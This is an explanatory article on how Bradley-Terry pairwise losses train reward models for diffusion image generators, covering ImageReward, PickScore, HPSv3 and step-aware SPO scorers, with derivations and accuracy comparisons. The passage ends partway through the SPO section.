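# Pairwise preference losses for training reward models on diffusion model outputs

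## How comparisons become scores, and how a diffusion model makes an image

A reward model is a neural network that takes a generated sample and its prompt and returns a single number meant to track human preference. Developers of image and video generators use reward models, or scorers, in place of human judges because a training run produces far more samples than people could look at. The scorer learns from human judgments, usually comparisons. An annotator looks at two images generated from the same prompt and picks the better one, which is called the winner of the pair. The other image is the loser.

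The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a pairwise loss named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Researchers adopted it for image generation from work on language models. This was easy for finished images, because an image simply replaces the text answer. Diffusion models, which most image and video systems use, make scoring harder because they build an image by removing noise over many steps, and for much of that process there is little image to judge.

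### From choices to scores

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often still say which of two answers is better. Comparisons don't include scores, so scores have to be inferred from them using an assumption about how people choose.

Bradley and Terry published their assumption in 1952 (the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s, for tournament results). Every item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

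$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write $p = e^{r}$ and let the network produce $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

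where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. Elo ratings in chess follow the same formula in different units.

The loss is one step further on. Write $r_w$ for the winner's score, $r_l$ for the loser's, and $\Delta = r_w - r_l$ for the reward gap. The model gives probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ to the choice the annotator actually made. Maximum likelihood looks for the network weights that make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns a product over pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise:

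$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right]$$

The loss is an average over the labelled pairs, and minimizing it is logistic regression with the difference between two scores as the input. Lambert (2026) works through the same algebra for text in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Why a sigmoid, though, and not some other S-shaped curve? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to both values and picks the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the chance of preferring A is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in true values. If the difference follows a Gaussian, the result is the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, from 1927:

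$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one judgement. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats the two models as one formula with interchangeable curves. The curves differ mostly at the extremes. When both models are trained by log-likelihood, the penalty for a badly misranked pair grows in proportion to the gap under Bradley-Terry and roughly with the square of the gap under Thurstone, so a wrong label can harm training more under Thurstone. Thurstone's formula also has an explicit noise term, which the image scorer DiNa-LRM increases as the images get noisier.

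The loss entered deep learning through work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which behaviour was better. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the loss to whole summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied it to answers in general. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the same formula for images.

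### What the loss settles and what it leaves open

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all the images for one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing alone, and training on same-prompt pairs doesn't justify saying that a castle image scoring 2.3 is better than a cat image scoring 1.9. People who need a zero point choose one by convention. The summarisation team shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, while Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean zero and a constant spread.

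Under the model, the gap between two images' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the winner. A gap of 1 means that about 73 people in 100 would prefer the winner, and a gap of 2 means about 88.

How strongly does a single pair act on the network during training? Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\left(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\right)$$

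so a pair's pull is one minus the win probability that the model already assigns to the winner. The pull pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts. Four gaps give a feel for the numbers:

| Reward gap | Predicted chance for the winner | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

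A pair that the scorer ranks the wrong way round by 2 points produces a gradient on the scores almost fifty times as large as a pair it ranks correctly by 4. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if an annotator clicked the wrong image, it makes the mistaken label one of the most influential in the batch. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, no outcome gets a probability below 0.05, the loss on a pair cannot exceed about 3.0, and the gradient from a misranked pair approaches zero as the score gap grows.

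In theory, disagreement between annotators is less of a problem than error, because the loss can recover the degree of agreement from yes-or-no votes. Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer image A to image B. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, each vote for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

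In practice, hardly any pair gets 100 votes. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with a public leaderboard of chatbots, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in one comparison. The network has to infer the rest by generalising from features that many samples share, and it cannot tell from one vote for a portrait whether the annotator cared about the hands or the lighting. The ordering of two images is therefore more reliable than the exact gap between their scores. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry form is optional, since picking the best sample requires only the right order. That argument is convincing for ranking, but less so when a training method uses the size of the score, as some methods for image generators do.

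The two-outcome formula does not cover ties. Christiano and colleagues split the label for a tie equally between the two clips, and some later video scoring models give ties their own probability.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from a fixed recipe for destroying images. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it, a forward process gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns a process that runs in the opposite direction. The simplest forward process is a straight line between a clean image $x_0$ and an array $\varepsilon$ of Gaussian noise:

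$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0, where the image is clean, to 1, where only noise remains. The weight of the noise relative to the image is $t/(1-t)$, which is $1/9$ at $t = 0.1$, $1$ at $t = 0.5$, and $9$ at $t = 0.9$.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) used this straight path for Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI's text-to-image model. Strictly speaking, models of this kind are rectified-flow or flow-matching models, but many papers, including *ConceptAttention* (2025), call them diffusion models, and the looser usage is harmless here. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions and number their steps, often from 0 to 1000, so the same value of $t$ does not mean the same amount of noise in every system. Some flow-matching papers, including that of Ouyang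 and colleagues, reverse the direction of $t$ in their flow-matching formulas, with noise at 0 and data at 1. From here on, $t = 0$ means a clean image and $t = 1$ means pure noise.

Training needs no human input beyond captioned images. The procedure draws a clean image, a noise array and a noise level, mixes them, and gives the network the mixture, the noise level and the prompt. The network's target is the velocity $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, the direction in which the mixture moves as noise increases. To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise at $t = 1$ and moves against that direction in small steps. A step from level $t$ to a lower level $t'$ is

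$$x_{t'} = x_t + (t' - t)\,v(x_t, t)$$

*AnyStyle* (2026), a paper on transferring artistic style, uses the same rule. With four equal steps, the levels would be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Coarse structure emerges in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones. Esser and colleagues tested samplers with 5 to 50 steps.

At any point along the way the network's output also implies a guess at the final result, the predicted clean image:

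$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v(x_t, t)$$

Substituting the true velocity gives back the clean image: $(1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon - t(\varepsilon - x_0) = x_0$. But the network only estimates the velocity. At high noise, many different clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, as *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) notes, and the prediction that minimises squared error is their average. If a noisy state is equally compatible with a dog facing left and a dog facing right, the predicted clean image is a blur of both. At $t = 1$, the prediction is the mean of all the images that fit the prompt. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) notes that the mean is a single estimate and does not describe the range of plausible images.

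Most systems run this process on compressed images rather than pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this approach to save computation. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, learns to represent each image as a compact array, called a latent, that keeps the visually relevant content. The diffusion model adds noise to latents and removes it from them, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the final, clean latent into pixels. So $x_0$ in the formulas above usually stands for a latent, and $x_t$ for a noisy latent. Research on decoders continues; *PiD* (2026), for instance, replaces the usual decoder with a diffusion model that decodes and enlarges the image at the same time.

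A reward model can score decoded images, as a human judge does, or score latents directly. Working in pixel space lets it build on networks that already connect images with language. But in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch between a pixel-space reward model and a latent generator complicates training and adds overhead, especially for methods that send gradients from the score back to the generator.

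### Labels for finished images, scores for noisy ones

Annotators judge finished images, but training the generator may require a step-wise reward, which is a score for an intermediate state. A single score after fifty denoising steps doesn't show which steps were responsible for the result.

Language models face a version of this problem, since their reward models also tend to score whole answers. But half of a written answer is still readable, and the words already generated normally don't change. A diffusion sampler, by contrast, revises the entire latent at every step, and an early state may contain almost nothing that a person could judge.

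One workaround is to decode the predicted clean image and give it to an ordinary pixel-space scorer. This works tolerably when little noise remains. At high noise, the predicted image is a blurred average of the possible clean images, and the score of an average generally differs from the average of the scores. For example, averaging two good images of dogs can produce a bad one. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the substitution is biased when a sampler uses it to steer generation towards high rewards.

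Another way is to train a scorer on noisy latents. Nobody has labelled these, so training usually relies on inherited labels, which are preferences between two finished samples applied unchanged to their noised versions. For example, *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) encodes labelled images into latents, adds noise at a randomly chosen level, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss as if the annotators had compared the noisy versions.

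Inherited labels let one set of annotations cover every noise level, but they may be unreliable. In the straight-line formula, the clean image is scaled by $1 - t$, so at $t = 0.9$ only a tenth of the original difference between winner and loser remains, and the noise has nine times the weight of the image. A noisy latent made from the loser is also compatible with many clean images that the annotator never saw, and some of them may be better than the winner.

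At $t = 1$ both latents are pure noise, so they carry no information about which image was preferred. The best a scorer can do is predict a gap of 0, which leaves the loss at 0.69. Each pair still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the predicted gap. The resulting updates to the network cancel only on average, so a network with enough capacity can memorise the noise. Liu and colleagues are concerned about these uninformative gradients. Other systems handle noisy states differently. Diffusion-DPO, for example, avoids a separate scorer by computing an implicit reward from how far the generator has moved from a frozen copy of itself.

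### Using and checking a scorer

Developers use a trained scorer in several ways. They can rank a batch of samples with it and keep the best, or use it to pick the winners and losers for training a generator. Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) treats the score as a differentiable function of the image and backpropagates it into the generator's weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, generates a group of samples for one prompt and updates the generator to make those that score above the group's average more likely.

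The arbitrary constant per prompt does not affect any of these uses, provided scores are compared only within a prompt. It does not change the ranking of the images, the gradient with respect to an image, or a score's difference from the group's average.

The most common test of a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it ranks the human-preferred sample higher. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with one another. InstructGPT's reward models matched the preferences of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time, while the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be close to what the labels allow. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores in a pair. Two scorers can have identical accuracy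 even if one's gaps are all 0.01 and the other's are all 4, though they would behave very differently in a training method that depends on the size of the score.

A reward model that is accurate on held-out pairs can still fail when a generator is optimised against it. During training, the generator drifts towards samples that differ from the ones people labelled and that the reward model scores too highly. The result is over-optimisation, in which the generator's score on the reward model rises while real quality or diversity falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early measurement of this effect. The researchers trained summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting model, and had people compare the outputs with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further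 optimisation, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preferences.

Something similar happened when Ouyang and colleagues steered an image generator with the gradient of PickScore, a widely used model that scores finished images. Weak guidance changed almost nothing, and artefacts spread through the images as the guidance got stronger. They blame the gradient itself, which can act like an adversarial attack on the scorer when the reward changes unevenly from one image to the next.

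## Scoring finished images: ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 use the Bradley-Terry loss almost unchanged from language models. Each adds a single-number output to a network that already relates images to text, and is trained on pairs of finished images made from the same prompt. ImageReward and PickScore, both from spring 2023, are mostly of historical interest, though researchers still use them as baselines. HPSv3, from August 2025, is closer to current practice.

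### ImageReward: pairs from rankings

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took user prompts, with four to nine images each, from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and generated images. Annotators from a labelling company rated every image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked each prompt's images from best to worst. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts.

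A ranking of $k$ images without ties contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so four images give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The data set contains 136,892 pairs in total. The loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each pair.

Sorting nine images once produces 36 pairs with little labeling effort, but the pairs are not independent evidence. A single badly misplaced image can put the wrong label on as many as eight of them, and each wrong label enters the loss as a separate observation.

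The backbone, meaning the pretrained network under the scoring layer, is BLIP. In BLIP the words of the prompt can attend to parts of the image. CLIP, the better-known alternative, encodes the image and the text separately and compares only the two resulting vectors. Xu and colleagues trained both on about 8,000 prompts and got 65.1% pairwise accuracy with BLIP and 63.0% with CLIP. BLIP needed only 1,000 prompts to match CLIP's figure. (They suspect that BLIP's pretraining data may explain part of the difference.)

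The reward model converged quickly and then overfitted, so ImageReward froze 70% of the transformer layers and searched for a learning rate and batch size that worked. Increasing the training data from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

### PickScore: a softmax with room for ties

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. In its web app, a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again. The team also tried showing four images, and two images without a tie button, but this format produced more engagement and better agreement between raters. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

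PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model. Its score is $s = T u$, where $u$ is the inner product of the text vector and the image vector and $T$ is a learned scale that CLIP's developers call a temperature. A softmax over the two images turns the scores into predicted shares $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far these shares lie from a target $(p_1, p_2)$:

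$$L = p_1(\log p_1 - \log \hat{p}_1) + p_2(\log p_2 - \log \hat{p}_2)$$

The target is (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the user picked an image and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

This looks like a different loss from ImageReward's, but it isn't. Take the winner's share and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{T u_w}$:

$$\hat{p}_w = \frac{e^{T u_w}}{e^{T u_w} + e^{T u_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T(u_w - u_l)}} = \sigma\big(T(u_w - u_l)\big)$$

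With a target of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the loser's term vanishes and $\log 1$ is zero, which leaves

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(T(u_w - u_l)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with reward $r = Tu$. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) do the same algebra, with one sign error in an intermediate step, and note that HPSv2 also used the softmax form. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) includes a temperature directly in the Bradley-Terry loss.

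CLIP's vectors have length 1, so $u$ lies between −1 and 1 and the scores of two images can differ by at most 2. Without the temperature $T$, the model could never give a winner more than an 88% chance. With $T = 100$, a difference of 0.01 in $u$ becomes a reward gap of 1, which gives the winner a 73% chance. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking but does change the size of every gap, so anyone using PickScore in a method that depends on gap sizes has to know whether the scores include $T$.

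For a tie, the same formula gives

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\Delta) - \log 2$$

which is zero when the reward gap $\Delta$ is zero and grows in both directions. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together with force $|\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5|$. The model never predicts how often people will declare a tie, unlike the tie model that some video scorers use.

Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so that a few heavily used prompts could not dominate. To limit overfitting, they trained for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one pass through the data, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation. They also banned users who judged unreasonably fast, to reduce careless labels. When they scored each image against all the others in its batch, as in CLIP's original training, accuracy fell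 from 70.5% to 65.2%.

### Reading accuracy beside human agreement

ImageReward picked the image that people preferred in 65.1% of 6,399 held-out comparisons. On a separate set of 778 pairs, the annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 71.2% of the time. The rate at which two people agree is not an upper limit on a scorer's accuracy, so these figures don't show that ImageReward could not have done better.

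Suppose three quarters of people prefer image A in every pair. Two people chosen at random then agree only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), while a scorer that always picks A matches a random person 75% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agreement rate of 65.3% would put the ceiling on a scorer's accuracy near 78% if all pairs were equally contentious. But if people were unanimous about 31% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 65.3%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. Later results suggest the ceiling is closer to the lower figure, since HPSv3 has a much larger backbone and about eleven times as many training pairs, yet reaches only 66.8% on ImageReward's test set.

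The ceiling on accuracy is higher when the test label is a majority vote. If three quarters of people prefer A, a majority of nine annotators would choose A about 95% of the time. This would help explain how HPSv2 can score 83.3% on a test set from its own data set, HPDv2, even though Ma and colleagues put the average agreement among annotators at 59.9%.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% accuracy superhuman because human experts scored 68.0% on the same 500 test examples. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team, and they had to guess the choice of a stranger who had written the prompt with a particular image in mind. As Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore means that PickScore predicts a user's taste slightly better than another person who sees only the prompt and the two images.

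PickScore's metric also differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy. A prediction earns a full point for matching the label and half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8%, and always predicting a tie would score the same if 68 of the 500 test labels were ties. PickScore's 70.5% is therefore about 14 points above chance and isn't directly comparable with ImageReward's 65.1%.

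### HPSv3: scores with error bars

The first version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) learned from choices scraped from Stability AI's Discord channel. HPSv2 is a CLIP model fine-tuned on HPDv2, a data set of 798,000 choices in which the newest generator is Stable Diffusion 2.0. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues built a new data set, HPDv3, with 1.17 million pairs and 1.08 million images. It includes outputs of recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, almost 58,000 high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the quality range, and choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

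Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for the Midjourney pairs and those taken from HPDv2. To qualify, an annotator had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The final training mix also included data from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, for a total of 1.52 million pairs.

Of the newly annotated pairs, the team kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.95. This figure reflects the measured ability of the annotators, not the split of their votes, so a pair can pass even when the annotators disagree. An example record in the documentation that Ma and colleagues published with their code has 12 votes against 7 and a confidence of 0.99999. Training uses these votes only to label one image the winner, and the loss then keeps widening the gap between the two images' scores. A loss that used all 19 votes would instead pull the gap towards $\log(12/7)$,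 or about 0.54.

The loss has another way of handling doubt. Instead of a single score, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each image, and the true score is treated as a draw from a Gaussian with these parameters. (This $\sigma$ is a number; the sigmoid appears below by name.) The chance that the winner beats the loser is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both draws:

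$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \iint \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)\,\mathcal{N}(r_w \mid \mu_w, \sigma_w)\,\mathcal{N}(r_l \mid \mu_l, \sigma_l)\,dr_w\,dr_l$$

The loss is minus the log of this probability. A standard approximation makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$P \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2)/8}}\right)$$

When both deviations are zero, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry. As they grow, the probability moves towards one half. Take two images whose means differ by 2:

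| Standard deviation of each score | Loss if the label agrees with the means | Loss if the label contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 2 | about 0.32 | about 1.30 |

Higher uncertainty raises the loss slightly on pairs that the model ranks correctly and lowers it a lot on pairs that it ranks wrongly. If more than about one in five labels contradict the predicted means, higher uncertainty gives the lower overall loss.

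For a single pair, the network could get almost the same effect by halving the gap between the means, so one label isn't enough to distinguish a small gap from a large but uncertain one. The extra uncertainty parameter becomes useful when the model compares an image with many others, because it can raise that image's uncertainty without changing its score. The parameter is less suited to handling careless clicks, since those errors come from the annotator rather than from either image.

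The released code reports only $\mu$. When two HPSv3 scores differ by 2, the model's predicted chance that the higher-scoring image is preferred is closer to 50% than the 88% that plain Bradley-Terry would give. How much closer depends on the standard deviations, which users don't normally see.

The Gaussian loss improved accuracy only modestly. Ma and colleagues trained the same backbone with the ordinary pairwise loss and with the Gaussian version, which was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on Pick-a-Pic and 0.1 to 0.7 points more accurate on the other three test sets. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses the Gaussian loss, to train a scorer of edited images.

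### Backbone and data

HPSv3's larger change was its backbone, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. This is a language model that also takes images as input, so the prompt and the picture interact through many layers. A small network on top outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Ma and colleagues trained all of the roughly seven billion parameters for two passes through the data, whereas Xu and colleagues had to freeze most of a far smaller network.

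They report these accuracies, in percent:

| Scorer | Backbone | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

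The Pick-a-Pic column is the least trustworthy. Its figures for CLIP, ImageReward and PickScore match those of Kirstain and colleagues, who gave half-points for ties, and it isn't clear that the other rows follow the same rule. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 63.8% for PickScore and 67.3% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic's test split, so the ranking of the two is more reliable than the exact figures. Liu and colleagues later added latent scorers to a comparison on several of the same test sets.

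On HPDv3, HPSv3 is more than 11 points ahead of every older scorer. Two further experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that this gain required both the new backbone and the new data. A CLIP backbone trained on the new data reached 63.5%, and the HPSv3 model trained only on older data reached between 63.4% and 66.6%, depending on the data set. Those results are roughly level with PickScore and HPSv2, while the two changes together gave 76.9%. Model size also mattered, since the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with the new data and did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets.

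Scorers trained on old data may do worse on recent images because they learned mainly to spot obvious faults. When early generators made both images in a pair, one often had such a fault, such as a distorted hand, and a scorer could do well by detecting it. Recent generators make fewer of these mistakes, so the preference depends on differences that the scorer had little reason to learn. PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% on HPDv2 to 65.6% on HPDv3. Ma and colleagues also found that HPSv2 gave identical scores to three newer generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev.

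HPSv3 is also less accurate on data from outside its own collection. *AutoRubric-T2I* tested it on prompts and images from five other benchmarks, where its overall accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 74.0% on its own test split. PickScore got 57.4% and ImageReward 53.0%. Even with a seven-billion-parameter backbone and a million new comparisons, HPSv3 was only two points more accurate than PickScore on unfamiliar material. The 2026 paper on its successor, *HPSv3++*, reports an experiment in which one copy of the generator Qwen-Image was trained with HPSv3++ as the reward and another with HPSv3. Annotators preferred the first copy's images in 77.5% of comparisons on 100 prompts.

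HPSv3's newer backbone at least partly fixed a serious weakness in judging spatial relations and counts. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired one image with a correct and an incorrect description and checked which description each model scored higher. Because the image is the same both times, its beauty cannot determine the result. On a test of spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, ImageReward scored 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, all practically at chance, while HPSv3 scored 85.9%. On a counting test, the older three scored between 53% and 56%, and HPSv3 scored 62.7%.

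A vision-language model with no preference training did better still, scoring 97.0% on spatial relations and 70.5% on counting. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens the backbone's understanding of images. Their before-and-after comparison is slightly flawed because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, while HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL according to its paper and code. But they saw the same decline when they fine-tuned another model, and freezing most of its layers or limiting the size of the updates helped only slightly.

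Su and colleagues argue that a scorer can get most labels right by judging looks, because the winner and loser in a pair usually differ in style and faults as well as in how well they match the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the more faithful one. Su and colleagues add pairs that share an image but differ in the prompt, and leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. These pairs also compare scores across prompts, so they partly constrain the constant that the usual loss leaves free for each prompt. Generators trained with the resulting scorer did better by an average of 5.5% on GenEval, a test of prompts with several objects, colours and positions.

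Current systems use the same loss with larger models and datasets. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry scorer with a 27-billion-parameter backbone and around 5 million pairwise votes on images from more than 100 generators, collected up to June 2026. The developers filtered out careless voters before training. They used separate rewards to check whether images followed the prompt, since the preference score does not explicitly measure this, and kept PickScore as a second preference reward.

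### Scoring an image that isn't finished

Liu and colleagues note that larger backbones use more computation and memory when a training run calls the scorer repeatedly. A scorer of the same kind that needed less of both would still have trouble with the intermediate steps of generation, because every pair in these data sets consists of finished images.

Xu and colleagues tested how ImageReward scores the predicted clean image partway through denoising. For one prompt, they generated images from several random seeds in 40 steps and plotted the scores along the way. All the scores were low up to step 15. Some of the better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good results from bad ones only after step 30. One prompt is weak evidence for the exact boundaries, but the pattern is consistent with early predictions being blurry.

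A blurred intermediate image may deserve a low score as it stands, but a step-wise reward has to predict the quality of the finished image. The scorer was not trained on pairs of blurred images labeled by which one led to the better finished image, so it ranks them by extrapolation.

Xu and colleagues designed Reward Feedback Learning around this limit. It stops denoising at a random point in the last 10 of the 40 steps, scores the predicted image there, and sends the gradient back through that one step. The first 30 steps, in which the layout takes shape, get no direct feedback. When they always used the final step rather than a random one, training was very unstable and the results were bad. With the random choice, people preferred the tuned model's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on user prompts.

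## SPO: a preference model that knows the generation step

Reward Feedback Learning gives direct feedback only on the last quarter of the denoising steps. In *Step-aware Preference Optimization* (SPO), Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to cover earlier steps by training a scorer on noised images, with the step number as an extra input. SPO targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two older text-to-image models, and newer work has mostly moved to scorers that read latents directly and to GRPO. Some later methods still make pairs as SPO does, by branching both samples from the same noisy state.

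### One label for a whole trajectory

SPO was designed to improve on Diffusion-DPO and a similar method, D3PO. Both apply a preference between two finished images to every generation step, so every intermediate state of the winning image counts as a winner. Diffusion-DPO gets these states by adding noise to the finished images, while D3PO keeps the states that the generator passed through. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, calls the assumption that the preference is constant across steps a key limitation of the approach.

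Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog." One wins because it shows both animals in the right arrangement, but the other has finer background detail and more natural contact between the animals. Layout forms early in generation and texture forms late, so the losing image's late steps were better, yet the label trains the generator away from them.

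A second argument doesn't depend on the split between layout and texture. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, which introduces a method called TailorPO, define the value of a noisy state as the average reward of the finished images it could lead to:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0) \mid x_t\right]$$

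The finished image is a single draw from that distribution, so a promising state can lead to a poor image by chance. This argument holds only if the sampler adds noise at each step, as the samplers in SPO and TailorPO do. With a deterministic sampler, each state leads to exactly one image and has that image's value.

Ren and colleagues show examples of trajectories whose order changes along the way, according to both an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, but these don't establish how often the order changes. The intermediate values are estimates based on predicted clean images, so some reversals may be estimation errors. Diffusion-DPO does improve generators with inherited labels, which suggests the labels are useful on average but noisy.

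### Building the step-aware scorer

The scorer starts from PickScore's weights and trains on the same Pick-a-Pic comparisons. For each pair, the training procedure draws a step number between 0 (clean) and 1000 (pure noise), adds the same noise to both images, and keeps the pair's original label. Subtracting one noisy latent from the other cancels the noise and leaves a scaled-down copy of the difference between the clean latents, so the noise gives neither image an advantage.

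PickScore learned from clean pictures, and a noisy latent looks nothing like one. The generator therefore predicts the clean latent first:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

This is the same predicted clean image as before, written for older models, which mix image and noise with weights $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ and predict the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta$, instead of a velocity. The decoder turns the predicted image into pixels, and the scorer receives those pixels, the prompt and the step number.

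The step number acts on the layers of CLIP's image encoder. A small network converts it into a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$, which adjust the normalised activations $h$ in each block:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h\,(1 + \gamma_t) + \beta_t$$

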